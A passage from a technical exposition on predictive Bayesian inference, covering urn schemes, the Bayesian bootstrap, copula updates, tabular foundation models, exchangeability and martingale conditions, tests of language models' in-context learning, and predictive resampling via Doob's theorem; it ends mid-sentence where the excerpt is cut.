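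With three or more possible values, a different condition, proposed by the logician W. E. Johnson, leads to a linear forecast. Suppose the observations are exchangeable but not independent, and every finite sequence has positive probability. If the forecast for each value $j$ depends only on $n_j$, the number of times that value has occurred, and $n$, the total number of observations, it must have the form $(\alpha_j+n_j)/(\alpha+n)$. The prior is then a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two values.

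Johnson's condition is reasonable for unordered categories such as blood types, but not for counts. If a shop sells seven umbrellas on Monday, the urn rule raises the probability of selling seven on Tuesday and lowers the probabilities of six and seventy by the same proportion. In *Nonparametric predictive inference for discrete data via Metropolis-adjusted Dirichlet sequences*, Agnoletto, Rigon and Dunson (2025) let each observation also raise the probability of nearby counts. The drawback is that the forecast then depends on the order of the data.

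Other urns relax the condition in different ways. Suppose an ecologist has caught 100 insects and wants the probability that the next belongs to a new species. Under the standard extension of the Pólya urn to unlimited categories, that probability is α/(α+100) however many species she has found. The Pitman–Yor rule replaces α in the numerator with α + dk, where k is the number of species found so far and d is a constant between 0 and 1. With α = 1 and d = 0.5, the Pitman–Yor probability is 6% if she has found ten species and 26% if she has found fifty, compared with 1% in both cases under the standard rule.

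### Redrawing the observed values

The Bayesian bootstrap, which Donald Rubin introduced in 1981, predicts the next observation by drawing from an urn that contains only the data. Each of the n values already seen is equally likely to be drawn. The draw adds a copy of that value to the urn as a new observation, so the urn then holds n+1 values.

After seven heads in ten tosses, the Bayesian bootstrap gives heads a probability of 0.7 on the next toss. The implied posterior for the coin's bias is Beta(7,3), which is close to the Beta(8,4) posterior from a uniform prior. After ten heads in ten tosses, however, the Bayesian bootstrap gives tails a probability of zero on every future toss, whereas the uniform prior gives it 1/12 on the next toss.

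For continuous measurements, the rule gives zero probability to every value not yet seen, although nearly every new measurement will be a new value. Fong and colleagues call this "slightly problematic". Logarithmic loss can't be used to score the forecasts because it would be infinite. The problem matters less if the quantity of interest is an average or a regression coefficient, which does not depend on fine details of the distribution. The Bayesian bootstrap is then attractive because it needs no prior, no likelihood and almost no computing, provided that the sample is large enough to represent the population.

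### Updating a density directly

For continuous data, one would like the urn's simplicity without its spikes at the observed values. Hahn, Martin and Walker (2015), in *On recursive Bayesian predictive distributions*, found a way to do this by rewriting Bayes' rule for forecasts. Let $p_{n-1}$ be the forecast density before observation $y_n$ arrives, and $P_{n-1}(y)$ the probability it gives to values up to y. For any exchangeable Bayesian model with densities, the new forecast is

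$$p_n(y)=p_{n-1}(y)\;c_n\bigl(P_{n-1}(y),\,P_{n-1}(y_n)\bigr).$$

The factor $c_n$ is a copula density. It describes how two quantities depend on each other after each is converted to its rank between 0 and 1, and it equals 1 everywhere if they are independent. Here it is the joint density of the next two observations divided by the product of their separate densities. Each Bayesian model has a unique sequence of copulas. In the normal example above, $c_n$ is the copula density of two normal variables with correlation 1/(n+1). The correlation is 1/2 for the first update and 1/11 for the tenth, so each new observation changes the forecast less than the one before.

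A forecaster can therefore choose the copulas instead of a prior and likelihood. Hahn and colleagues started from a flexible Bayesian model that mixes an unlimited number of normal curves. Only its first update has a simple formula, so they repeated that update at every step with shrinking weights $w_n$:

$$p_n(y)=(1-w_n)\,p_{n-1}(y)+w_n\,p_{n-1}(y)\,c_\rho\bigl(P_{n-1}(y),P_{n-1}(y_n)\bigr).$$

The new forecast keeps most of the old one and adds a small bump around $y_n$. The bump narrows to a spike as the correlation ρ approaches 1, and in that limit, with weights of 1/n, the rule becomes the Bayesian bootstrap. Hahn and colleagues proved that the forecasts converge to the true density if that density is continuous, the weights are suitably small, and the tails of the starting density are not too thin.

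Under this shortcut, as under exact Bayesian updating, today's forecast equals the average of tomorrow's possible forecasts, because a copula density averages to 1 over the possible values of the new observation. They believed that the shortcut lost this property, but Fong and colleagues rely on it. The rule does lose exchangeability, meaning that its forecasts depend on the order of the data, so Fong and colleagues average them over ten random orders. They also nearly doubled the later weights, because the original ones understated uncertainty about the density.

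The method is fast. On the speeds of 82 galaxies, a standard test case, Fong and colleagues fitted the rule in half a second and simulated 1,000 possible densities in two seconds, while Markov chain Monte Carlo for the mixture model took 25 seconds. On data with two variables, ozone and solar radiation, their method took 11 seconds and Markov chain Monte Carlo took four minutes. The rule also predicted held-out records better than three alternatives on four data sets with 13 to 32 variables. One alternative was the mixture model, but it was fitted with a fast approximation that ignored correlations within each component, so the comparison is weak evidence about the mixture model itself.

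### Learning the rule from past cases

A forecaster may also have records of many earlier cases, such as thousands of students who took the same test. She can use them to train a sequence model, a program (now usually a neural network) that takes a history and returns probabilities for the next observation. Training adjusts the model's forecasts $\hat p$ to maximise the average log-likelihood of N past sequences:

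$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\log_2\hat p(x^i_{1:T})=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\log_2\hat p(x^i_{t+1}\mid x^i_{1:t}).$$

Let p be the true joint distribution of such sequences. As N grows, the average for any fixed model approaches its expected value, which splits into two parts:

$$E\bigl[\log_2\hat p(X_{1:T})\bigr]=-H(X_{1:T})-D(p\,\|\,\hat p),\qquad D(p\,\|\,\hat p)=E\left[\log_2\frac{p(X_{1:T})}{\hat p(X_{1:T})}\right].$$

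The entropy H does not depend on the model. The divergence D is the extra surprise from using $\hat p$ in place of p. It is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Maximising expected log-likelihood therefore minimises the divergence from the true joint distribution.

This also teaches the model a prior. Suppose each training sequence records ten tosses of a different coin from the 80/20 bag. About 68% of the sequences that start with a head continue with another, so the model does best by forecasting 0.68 after a first head. Bayes' rule gives the same number when the bag's contents are known. More generally, the true joint distribution averages over π, the actual distribution of θ among past cases, and a model that matches this joint distribution makes the same forecasts as a Bayesian whose prior is π. Estimating a prior from past cases is called empirical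 Bayes, and Ye and Namkoong identify training sequence models with this method.

The records need to cover many cases, because a million tosses of one coin provide no evidence about how biases vary between coins. They also need enough observations per case. The coin from the bag and the urn with 8/9 of a ball of each colour give the same probability to every sequence of three tosses, so a model trained only on three-toss records has no evidence for choosing between them. Yet after ten heads, the probability of another head is 0.8 for the coin and 0.925 for the urn.

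A network may also learn to rely on a question's position if, for example, every student answered the algebra questions before the geometry questions. Researchers therefore shuffle each case's question–answer pairs during training, keeping each answer with its question and the words in their original order. If the pairs are exchangeable, every shuffled sequence is as probable as the original, so shuffling supplies extra training examples. If they are not, the model learns an average over all orders. Shuffling makes predictions less dependent on order but does not guarantee that order has no effect.

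Ye and Namkoong tested these ideas in 2024 on synthetic data for which they could calculate the exact Bayesian answer. In each sequence, the outcome was a weighted sum of inputs plus noise, with new weights for every sequence. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict each outcome from the earlier ones. They compared the distribution of the weights implied by the model's forecasts with the exact posterior. With one input, the divergence between the two distributions was 10.7 after training on sequences of two observations, 0.083 with eight and 0.023 with 128. With eight inputs, it was 6.2 after training on sequences of eight observations and 0.19 with 128. These figures are for a network designed to respect exchangeability, which did better than shuffling alone.

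### Tabular models trained on synthetic data

Most people with a small table of data have no archive of similar tables. Prior-data fitted networks, which Samuel Müller and colleagues introduced in 2022, use simulated data instead. Their designers write a program that generates random data sets, then train a transformer to predict missing entries in them. *TabClustPFN* (2026) reports that TabPFN, the best-known example, was trained on about 130 million synthetic tables. For each table, the program draws a random network of causes and effects and generates the columns from it. The trained model predicts outcomes in a new table without further training.

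The prior in this case is the program that generates the tables. Training minimises the same divergence as before, so the forecasts approximate those of a Bayesian who holds that prior. The prior can be far too complicated to write as a formula, but somebody still has to design it. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes TabPFN's uncertainty as tightly linked to the designed prior.

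*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the original TabPFN handled at most 1,000 training rows and 100 numerical columns. Later models accept larger tables, and *Towards Reliable Scaling Laws for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that these models perform best on small and medium-sized data sets. Its experiments vary both the synthetic prior and the model size across more than 6,000 training runs. Designers can also build in a departure from exchangeability. *TabICLv2* (2026) describes a version of TabPFN for populations that drift, trained on synthetic tables whose causal relationships change over time.

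A tabular model normally predicts one column from the others, so it does not by itself predict a whole row. *TabMGP* (Ng, Fong and colleagues, 2025) solves this by drawing the input columns with the Bayesian bootstrap and the outcome with TabPFN. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) instead has the model generate a row one column at a time.

### How the rules compare

Ng and colleagues also compared several rules by using each one to simulate further data and construct a 95% region for the coefficients of a regression. They repeated this on 100 data sets in each of 30 settings and counted how often the region contained the true coefficients.

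In a linear regression with ten inputs, normal noise and only 20 observations, the Bayesian bootstrap's region contained the true parameter values 55% of the time, because 20 observations are too few to represent a population. The copula rule reached 99% and TabPFN 100%. On a real data set about a robot arm, TabPFN reached 95% and the copula rule only 63%. In a simulated problem with a yes-or-no outcome, TabPFN reached 84%, while the copula rule reached 100% with regions about twice as large. A conventional Bayesian method reached 53% on that problem, but its prior was centred on an estimate from the same data. Using the data twice makes a method overconfident, so this result is weak evidence against ordinary priors.

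The Bayesian bootstrap ran almost instantly, the copula rule took 10 to 20 seconds per sample, and TabPFN took about 70 seconds for categorical outcomes and 200 for continuous ones.

| Rule | Data needed | Main assumption | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior and likelihood | None before the first forecast | The likelihood has the right form | Negligible with a closed formula, often heavy without one |
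| Pólya urn | None before the first forecast | Order is irrelevant and different values are unrelated | Negligible |
| Bayesian bootstrap | A sample large enough to represent the population | Values not yet seen will not occur | Negligible |
| Copula update | A moderate sample, to set the width of the bumps | The density is smooth | Seconds to minutes |
| Model trained on past cases | Many cases with several observations each | The new case comes from the same population | Heavy training once, then cheap forecasts |
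| Pretrained tabular model | The new table only | The table resembles the synthetic ones | No new training, but the cost of a forecast grows with the square of the number of rows |

### When the population changes

A trained model applies the prior of its training population to every new case. Suppose a model has learned perfectly from coins whose biases follow a Beta(50,50) distribution, so that about 95% of them lie between 0.4 and 0.6. After s heads in n tosses, its probability of heads on the next toss is (50+s)/(100+n). This prior helps greatly when the new coin comes from the same population. After seven heads in ten tosses, the model gives heads a probability of 0.52, whereas a uniform prior gives too much weight to those tosses and yields 0.67.

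Suppose someone applies the model to coins from a different mint, and the first coin lands heads 90% of the time. After nine heads in ten tosses, the forecast is 0.54. After 90 in a hundred it is 0.70, and after 900 in a thousand it is 0.86. The uniform prior gives 0.83, 0.89 and 0.90.

Ye and Namkoong show that, for long sequences, the total extra loss from such a mismatch includes the term $\log_2(1/\pi(\theta^*))$, where $\theta^*$ is the value that best describes the new case and π is the density of the prior implied by the model. This term does not grow with the number of observations, so its contribution per observation shrinks to zero. For the 90% coin, the term is about 69 bits, compared with zero for the uniform prior.

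If the training population contained nothing like the new case, more data may never correct the forecasts. A model trained on the 80/20 bag gives heads a probability of 0.79 whenever heads lead by three, and 0.21 whenever tails lead by three. If the new coin is fair, the forecast keeps swinging between these extremes and never settles at 0.5. For this reason, *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) recommends a synthetic prior with the broadest possible coverage. However, forecasts from a broad prior improve more slowly in ordinary cases, as those from the uniform prior did with the nearly fair coin.

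A forecaster can check whether a borrowed rule fits the data before relying on it, by scoring its forecasts against outcomes. After 90 heads in 100 tosses, the Beta(50,50) prior's total log loss is 26 bits higher than the uniform prior's.

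## Checking that the predictions imply a parameter

A rule can score well against past outcomes without implying a parameter. The earlier rule that gives heads a probability of 0.9 after a head and 0.1 after a tail may predict a streaky sequence very well, but its forecasts are not averages over an unknown bias. A forecaster has to check whether her forecasts together imply a parameter θ before she treats uncertainty about future observations as uncertainty about θ.

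### Two conditions for exchangeable forecasts

Fortini, Ladelli and Regazzini proved in 2000 that a rule produces an infinitely exchangeable sequence if and only if it meets two conditions after every history h. In the version that Fortini and Petrone give, the forecast must ignore the order of the past observations, and swapping the next two observations must leave their joint probability unchanged. For any sets A and B of possible values, the second condition is

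$$P(X_{n+1}\in A,\,X_{n+2}\in B\mid h)=P(X_{n+1}\in B,\,X_{n+2}\in A\mid h).$$

The two conditions are enough because repeatedly swapping neighbours can produce any reordering. The second condition keeps the probability of the swapped pair the same, and the first keeps every later forecast the same.

The uniform prior's formula, (s+1)/(n+2) after s heads in n tosses, passes because it depends on the earlier tosses only through the number of heads, and because "head, then tail" and "tail, then head" both have probability (s+1)(n−s+1)/((n+2)(n+3)). The streaky rule fails because, after a head, it gives "head, then tail" a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 but "tail, then head" a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

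The conditions are hard to verify for complicated rules. In *A Predictive Approach to Bayesian Nonparametrics*, Berti, Dreassi and colleagues call this the main reason statisticians had made so little use of directly chosen predictive rules, and they propose requiring weaker conditions.

### The martingale condition

The weaker requirement is the martingale condition, under which today's forecast equals the average of tomorrow's possible forecasts:

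$$E\bigl[P(X_{n+2}\in A\mid h,X_{n+1})\mid h\bigr]=P(X_{n+1}\in A\mid h).$$

The left-hand side is today's forecast for the observation after next. If the condition holds after every history, all future observations have the same distribution given the past. Statisticians call such a sequence conditionally identically distributed (c.i.d.).

Every exchangeable sequence meets the condition, which follows from letting A in the swapping equation be the set of all values. But some sequences that meet the condition are not exchangeable. Berti and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who thinks older observations should count for less. For a coin, suppose each new forecast is 80% of the old forecast plus 20% of the latest result, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. Starting from 0.5, a head and then a tail lead to 0.48, while a tail and then a head lead to 0.52, so the sequence is not exchangeable.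 It still meets the condition because the expected next forecast always equals the current one.

Most of the conclusions of de Finetti's theorem still hold under the martingale condition. Fortini and Petrone report that the frequencies and the forecasts still converge to the same random limit. The sequence is also asymptotically exchangeable, meaning that it behaves more and more like an exchangeable sequence far in the future. The current forecast is the average of the possible limits, just as a Bayesian forecast is an average over a posterior. However, the sequence may not be stationary, meaning that stretches of the same length may have different joint distributions. If a sequence satisfies the martingale condition and is also stationary, it is exchangeable.

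Forecasts can converge to a limit that the forecaster would not endorse. In the forgetting rule, each toss moves the forecast by a fifth of the gap between the forecast and the result. At a forecast of 0.5, for example, every toss moves it by 0.1, so it cannot settle there. It can settle only at 0 or 1. A forecaster who uses this rule to discount old data is therefore committed to believing that the coin will eventually land the same way almost every time. If the weight on the latest toss instead shrinks as 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on, the rule becomes (s+1)/(n+2), and the limit can be anything between 0 and 1.

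When each observation can take only two values, the martingale condition and the swapping condition are the same equation. Let $p$ be the forecast for heads, and let $p_H$ and $p_T$ be the forecasts for heads after a further head or tail. The martingale condition is $p=p\,p_H+(1-p)\,p_T$, which rearranges to $p(1-p_H)=(1-p)p_T$. The left side is the probability of "head, then tail", and the right side is the probability of "tail, then head". So a rule for coin tosses is exchangeable if it meets the martingale condition and its forecasts don't depend on the order of past tosses.

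With three possible values, exchangeability requires more than equal forecasts for the first and second observations. Suppose a player's first move is equally likely to be rock, paper or scissors, and she always follows rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock. Before she plays, the forecast for her second move is also one third for each. But swapping the two moves can change the probability, since "rock, then paper" has probability 1/3 and "paper, then rock" has probability zero.

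### Ignoring past order is not enough

Mittal and colleagues construct a rule whose defect is the opposite of the forgetting rule's. It covers three observations, each 0 or 1. The first two are independent, and each is 1 with probability 2/3. The probability that the third is 0 equals the average of the first two, so it doesn't depend on their order.

Suppose the first observation is 1. The forecast that the second will be 0 is 1/3, and if it is 0, the third will be 0 with probability 1/2. If the second is 1, which has probability 2/3, the third is certain to be 0. The forecast that the third will be 0 is therefore 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 = 5/6, but the martingale condition requires it to be 1/3, the same as the forecast for the second. The same inconsistency appears in the probabilities of whole sequences, since 110 has probability 4/9 while 101 and 011 each have probability 1/9.

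The example matters because several transformer designs guarantee only that forecasts don't depend on the order of past observations. In a standard causal transformer, each observation can draw only on earlier ones. In the order-invariant designs, all past observations can draw on one another, and no signal marks their positions. Ye and Namkoong's network for exchangeable data, described in the previous section, works this way. Mittal and colleagues point out that such a design doesn't constrain how the forecast after ten observations relates to the forecast after eleven, so it does not guarantee exchangeability. *Flow Matching Neural Processes* (2025) acknowledges a similar gap in its design. The architecture makes the forecasts invariant to order, but only training encourages them to be consistent with one another.

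Mittal and colleagues also compared the two kinds of network on noisy observations of random smooth curves. The networks predicted about equally well on sequences no longer than those used in training. On longer ones, the causal network did about 10% better, and it needed up to 20% less training. It also took less computation to run, because it can store its earlier calculations, whereas the order-invariant network must redo them whenever an observation arrives. The computation needed to simulate $T$ observations grows as $T^2$ for the causal network and $T^3$ for the order-invariant one. Ye and Namkoong had found the order-invariant design better than shuffling alone on their regression data, so neither design has a general advantage in accuracy.

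### Why a finite sequence may have no parameter

De Finetti's theorem also requires that the sequence can be extended indefinitely and remain exchangeable. For example, if we draw both balls without replacement from an urn containing one white and one black, "white, then black" and "black, then white" each have probability 1/2, so the two draws are exchangeable. If they were independent given some probability θ of drawing white, the probability of two whites would be the average of θ². This is zero, so θ would have to be 0 with certainty. But the probability of two blacks is also zero, so θ would have to be 1 with certainty, and no distribution over θ satisfies both conditions.

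Drawing a white ball makes another white less likely. This cannot happen when observations are independent given θ, because seeing a value then either raises the probability of seeing it again or leaves it unchanged. The same problem arises if a quiz-setter shuffles ten true and ten false statements. The order of the answers is uninformative, but after one true statement the next is true with probability 9/19. A sequence model trained on such quizzes would learn this pattern correctly, and its forecasts would not imply a parameter.

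For a short stretch of a long sequence, the problem is small. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved in 1980 that if k observations are the first of n exchangeable ones, each with c possible values, then some mixture of independent draws gives nearly the same probabilities. As *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy* (2024) states the result, the total variation distance between the two is at most

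$$\frac{2ck}{n}.$$

For ten yes-or-no answers from a population of 1,000 people, the bound is 0.04, so no event's probability differs by more than four percentage points. For ten of the twenty quiz answers, the bound is 2, which rules nothing out because probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. If the number of possible values is unlimited, the bound grows as $k^2/n$ instead. Neither rate can be improved in general. *Online Learning in the Random Order Model* (2025) describes an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls, where the gap between drawing with and without replacement grows roughly in proportion to the fraction of balls drawn.

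### Testing a rule in practice

Nobody can test every history, but three kinds of test catch many violations. The simplest is to shuffle the history and see whether the forecast changes. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) did this for language models fine-tuned to predict people's choices in psychology experiments, using 50 random shuffles for each forecast. In one task, 768 participants picked the odd one out of three objects, and the order of earlier trials carried no information. The fine-tuned models' forecasts hardly varied across the shuffles. In another task, participants chose between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones, and each offer depended on the previous answer. The forecasts for this task changed with the order, as they should have, because the experiment could never have produced the shuffled histories.

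The three-observation rule of Mittal and colleagues would pass any shuffling test. To catch it, one compares the forecast for the next observation with the forecast for the one after. For a coin this takes three forecasts: the current one, the one that would follow a head and the one that would follow a tail. After seven heads in ten tosses, the uniform prior gives 2/3 now, 9/13 after another head and 8/13 after a tail. The weighted average, 2/3 × 9/13 + 1/3 × 8/13, is 2/3 again. When there are too many possible values to list, one can sample the next observation from the rule and average the forecasts that follow. (An estimated information gain below zero is another warning sign, because a coherent rule can't produce one.)

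Small discrepancies can accumulate over a long simulation. If a model goes wrong on 1% of steps, 63% of 100-step simulations will contain at least one error. A long simulation should therefore also be checked for drift, which is a systematic change in the average simulated observation as the simulation gets further from the real data. Under the martingale condition, this average stays the same at every distance.

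### Language models on these tests

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, applied such tests to language models of the time, including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their motivating example is a drug trial with 100 patients, half of whom have results. A company uses a language model to simulate the other half, then uses the simulations to decide whether to continue the trial. If just adding the simulated patients to the model's input changes its forecasts on average, the model is treating invented data as evidence. Falck, Wang and Holmes call this an "introspective hallucination".

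In the main coin experiment, each model saw 50 tosses of a coin with bias 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 and then simulated more. One test statistic compared the averages of earlier and later simulated tosses. Another measured whether the dependence between two simulated tosses changed with the distance between them, which it should not do under the martingale condition. Falck and colleagues compared both statistics with the range that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would produce. Over 25 simulated tosses, most models stayed within the range, with GPT-4 the main exception. Violations were more frequent over 100 tosses. With normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, even over a short simulation. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data were sentences about patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

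Falck and colleagues also measured how the spread of the simulated results shrank as the models saw more real tosses. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, the spread shrank more slowly than it would for a Bayesian, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen few tosses. They concluded that these models do not learn from examples in a Bayesian way.

In a later study, *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that conclusion but dispute its importance for prediction. They calculate how much sensitivity to order increases log loss. Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 0.6 after one ordering of a history and 0.8 after another, and the correct forecast is 0.7. Averaging the two gives the correct forecast, but using one ordering at random adds 0.036 bits of loss per toss on average. They prove that the expected extra loss from a single ordering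 equals the extra loss of the averaged forecast plus a nonnegative term. *Incremental Transformer Neural Processes* (2026) derives a similar split and calls the second term the exchangeability gap.

For the open-weight model Qwen2.5, this loss was small. After 256 examples of a binary sequence, the 7-billion-parameter version lost 0.020 bits per forecast relative to the exact Bayesian answer, and the 14-billion version lost 0.011. With four possible symbols, the losses were 0.039 and 0.022 bits. (Before scoring, Chlon and colleagues mixed 1% of a uniform distribution into the forecasts.)

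Such losses hardly matter for predicting the next symbol, but they matter more for measuring uncertainty about a parameter. After 256 tosses, a Bayesian with a uniform prior has only about 0.003 bits of reducible uncertainty about the next toss, and the model's error is several times larger than that.

Averaging forecasts over many orderings of the history removes their dependence on order, but the averaged rule can still violate the martingale condition. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) therefore combines this averaging with a filter that discards simulated data inconsistent with Bayesian behaviour.

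### Whether the martingale condition is needed

Researchers who use TabPFN, the tabular model from the previous section, have responded to its violations of the martingale condition in opposite ways. Nagler and Rügamer (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors*, take only TabPFN's first forecast and then update it with a copula rule that meets the condition exactly. This guarantees that the forecasts converge, but any error in the first one carries over into the result.

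Ng and colleagues keep TabPFN for every step. They argue that the martingale condition is sufficient for a limit but not necessary, and they check for stability directly by tracking how far the estimated coefficients move from their starting values as the simulation adds rows. The average distance should level off above zero. In most of their 30 settings it did so within 500 simulated rows, and the slower ones took up to 1,000. Despite the violations of the martingale condition, their 95% regions contained the true coefficients at least 90% of the time in all 16 linear regression settings, but only 78% of the time in one problem with a yes-or-no outcome. Even if the distance is flat after 1,000 rows, a limit may not exist, and Ng and colleagues advise caution whenever the distance does not level off.

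Theory supports a position between the two. In *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales*, Battiston and Cappello (2026) allow the forecasts made after n observations for the next observation and the one after it to differ by a small amount $\xi_n$. If these amounts have a finite expected sum over all n, the forecasts still converge to a random limit and the sequence is still asymptotically exchangeable. They call such sequences almost c.i.d. *Weak convergence of predictive distributions* (2025) proves convergence under a related condition, and *Limit theorems for almost conditionally identically distributed random variables* (2026) adds central limit theorems, which describe how the forecasts and frequencies vary around their limits.

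The finite sum is important. Suppose that after toss n there is a 1/n chance that someone replaces the coin with a new one of random bias. Replacements become rare, so any short stretch far in the future almost certainly comes from one coin and looks exchangeable. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so replacements never stop and the forecast does not converge. *Some cautionary tales about Bayesian predictive inference* (2026) gives a formal example of an asymptotically exchangeable sequence whose forecasts do not converge. If the replacement probability were 1/n², the sum would be finite and replacements would eventually stop.

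A common shortcut satisfies the weaker condition. Suppose a forecaster of normal data with variance 1 always predicts a normal distribution centred on the average so far, as if that average were the true mean. After n observations, her forecast has variance 1 for the next observation and 1 + 1/(n+1)² for the one after. The differences between these two variances have a finite sum over n. Cui and Walker (2025), in *Martingale Posteriors from Score Functions*, study rules of this type and require only the parameter estimate, here the average, to be a martingale. After ten observations, the simulated long-run average has a variance of 0.095, against 0.1 for a Bayesian with a flat prior. Cui and Walker consider this difference no larger than the difference between two Bayesians with different priors.

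Other rules need tighter restrictions. A kernel density estimate predicts the next observation by placing a smooth bump on each past one. Battiston and Cappello show that a sequential version meets the martingale condition only if the bumps have zero width, which makes it the Bayesian bootstrap. Their proof of convergence covers widths that shrink exponentially with the number of observations, but not the slower rates usual in density estimation.

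Even if a limit exists, when the martingale condition is violated the current forecast may no longer be the average of the possible limits. This affects entropy calculations for the forecaster who predicts from the average so far. After ten observations her next forecast has variance 1, the same as the noise, so judging by its entropy she has nothing left to learn. But in her own simulations the long-run mean has a variance of 0.095. She can simulate the parameter without the martingale condition if the violations fade quickly enough, but she needs the condition to split the entropy of a forecast into noise and information.

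### When order matters

If a rule fails these tests because order is informative, a weaker symmetry, which de Finetti called partial exchangeability, may still imply a parameter. Its simplest form applies to groups. Suppose seven of ten patients recover in one hospital and two of ten in another. A forecaster may regard patients as exchangeable within each hospital but not between them. Each hospital then has its own recovery rate, and the prior is a joint distribution over the two rates. If she treats the rates as unrelated, with uniform priors, her forecasts for the next patients are 0.67 and 0.25. Pooling all twenty patients would give 0.45 for both. A joint prior in which the rates are correlated lets results from one hospital inform forecasts for the other.

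When each observation depends on the one before, the relevant counts are the numbers of each kind of transition. The sequences 0010 and 0100 both start with 0 and contain one step from 0 to 0, one from 0 to 1 and one from 1 to 0. The sequence 0001 has as many ones but different transitions. Diaconis and Freedman showed in 1980 that if sequences with the same start and the same transition counts are equally probable, and the process keeps returning to its starting value, then it is a mixture of Markov chains, which are processes in which the next value depends only on the current one. For a binary sequence, the parameter consists of the probability of a 1 after a 0 and the probability of a 1 after a 1. The streaky rule from the start of this section fits this scheme, with both numbers already known. *Proof of the Diaconis--Freedman Conjecture on partially-exchangeable processes* (2024) settles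 the case of processes that visit each value only finitely often. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) applies the same distinction to transformers, and notes that de Finetti's original theorem covers a transformer's output only if that output is exchangeable.

The answers to a questionnaire are usually not exchangeable on their own, because the questions differ. A student is more likely to answer an easy question correctly than a hard one, whichever comes first. The forecaster can still require that reordering the question–answer pairs leaves the joint probability of the answers, given the questions, unchanged. If this holds for every list of questions she might ask, including lists with repeats, then the person's latent parameter U determines a distribution of answers for each question, and the answers are independent given U.

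Both tests also work in this setting. A forecaster can shuffle the past pairs and see whether the prediction for a new question changes. She can also predict the answer to question B directly, then simulate an answer to question A and predict B again. Averaged over the simulated answers to A, the second prediction should equal the first. If people answer B differently after being asked A, for instance because a question about crime changes their view of the police, then a rule that passes these tests will predict their answers badly. The forecaster then has to treat the same question in a different position as a different question.

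## Simulating the missing data to obtain a distribution for the parameter

For a coin with a uniform prior, a formula gives the forecaster's distribution over the bias. Copula rules and trained networks have no such formula, but they can generate observations, and a theorem Joseph Doob published in 1949 shows that this is enough to obtain a distribution for the parameter.

### Doob's theorem

Doob did little more than outline a proof, and Miller (2018) fills in the details in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*. Suppose we draw θ from the prior and then draw observations independently from the distribution with that parameter. If θ is identifiable, meaning that different values give different distributions, then with probability one the posterior mean converges to the value of θ that generated the data, and the posterior concentrates around that value.

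The proof first shows that the posterior means converge. The current posterior mean is the average of the possible posterior means after the next observation, so the sequence of posterior means is a martingale. Provided θ has a finite mean, this martingale converges to the expected value of θ given the infinite sequence of observations. The second step shows that these observations determine θ, because they reveal the long-run frequency of every outcome and therefore the distribution behind the data.

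The second step fails without identifiability. For example, suppose we model a coin's probability of heads as θ², with θ between −1 and 1. No number of tosses can distinguish θ = 0.5 from θ = −0.5. If the prior is symmetric around zero, the posterior mean stays at zero, whatever θ is.

A forecaster can generate future observations in two ways. She can draw θ from her posterior and then draw observations given θ. Or, without drawing θ, she can repeatedly draw the next observation from her predictive distribution and add it to the history. Both methods give the same joint distribution over future observations. With the first method, Doob's theorem implies that the posterior mean converges to the θ she drew, so the limit has the posterior distribution. The limit must therefore have the same distribution with the second method. So drawing the unseen observations and computing the parameter from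 the completed data is equivalent to drawing the parameter from the posterior.

Critics object that the theorem guarantees convergence only for a set of parameter values with prior probability one. Miller gives the extreme case of a prior that puts all its probability on a single value. The theorem still applies, but the posterior can never converge to any other value. When θ has infinitely many dimensions, the posterior may fail to converge to the true value for a very large set of values, even under a prior that looks sensible. This limits what the theorem implies about learning from real data, but it does not affect the simulation, because simulated observations come from the forecaster's own rule.

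### Predictive resampling

Fong and colleagues turned Doob's result into a general method, which they call predictive resampling. It starts from n real observations and a predictive rule:

1. Compute the predictive distribution for the next observation.
2. Draw a value from it.
3. Add the value to the history as if it were real, and update the forecast.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 until the data set contains N observations.
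5. Compute the quantity of interest from the completed data set.
6. Return to the n real observations and repeat the whole process, typically 1,000 times or more.

The real observations are the same in every run, so the results differ only because the simulated observations differ. The spread of the results measures the forecaster's uncertainty about the quantity.

The update in step 3 is essential because without it the simulations would understate the uncertainty about the parameter. After seven heads in ten tosses, the uniform prior gives heads a probability of 2/3. If the forecaster simulated 1,000 tosses with this probability fixed, the share of heads would have a standard deviation of only 0.015 across simulations, and longer simulations would shrink it towards zero. With updating, an early streak of simulated heads raises the probability of further heads, so different simulations settle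 at different frequencies. The standard deviation of these frequencies approaches 0.13, the standard deviation of the Beta(8,4) posterior.

The ordinary bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, draws n new values from the observed data without updating between draws, and uses them to estimate how much a statistic would vary from one sample to another. The Bayesian bootstrap keeps the observed data and simulates an endless continuation, updating after every draw. For seven heads in ten tosses, the standard deviation for the proportion of heads is 0.145 with Efron's method and 0.138 with the Bayesian bootstrap. In the Bayesian bootstrap, the final shares of the n observed values have a known distribution, so one set of random weights drawn from it can replace a whole simulated continuation.

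### Quantities that index no model

In a conventional Bayesian analysis, the parameter picks out one distribution from a family, as θ does for a coin. Predictive resampling can also handle quantities that play no such role, because step 5 allows any calculation on the completed data. Let $F_\infty$ be the distribution to which the frequencies in the completed data converge, and let $\theta(F_\infty)$ be the quantity of interest. The martingale posterior is the distribution of this quantity given the real data:

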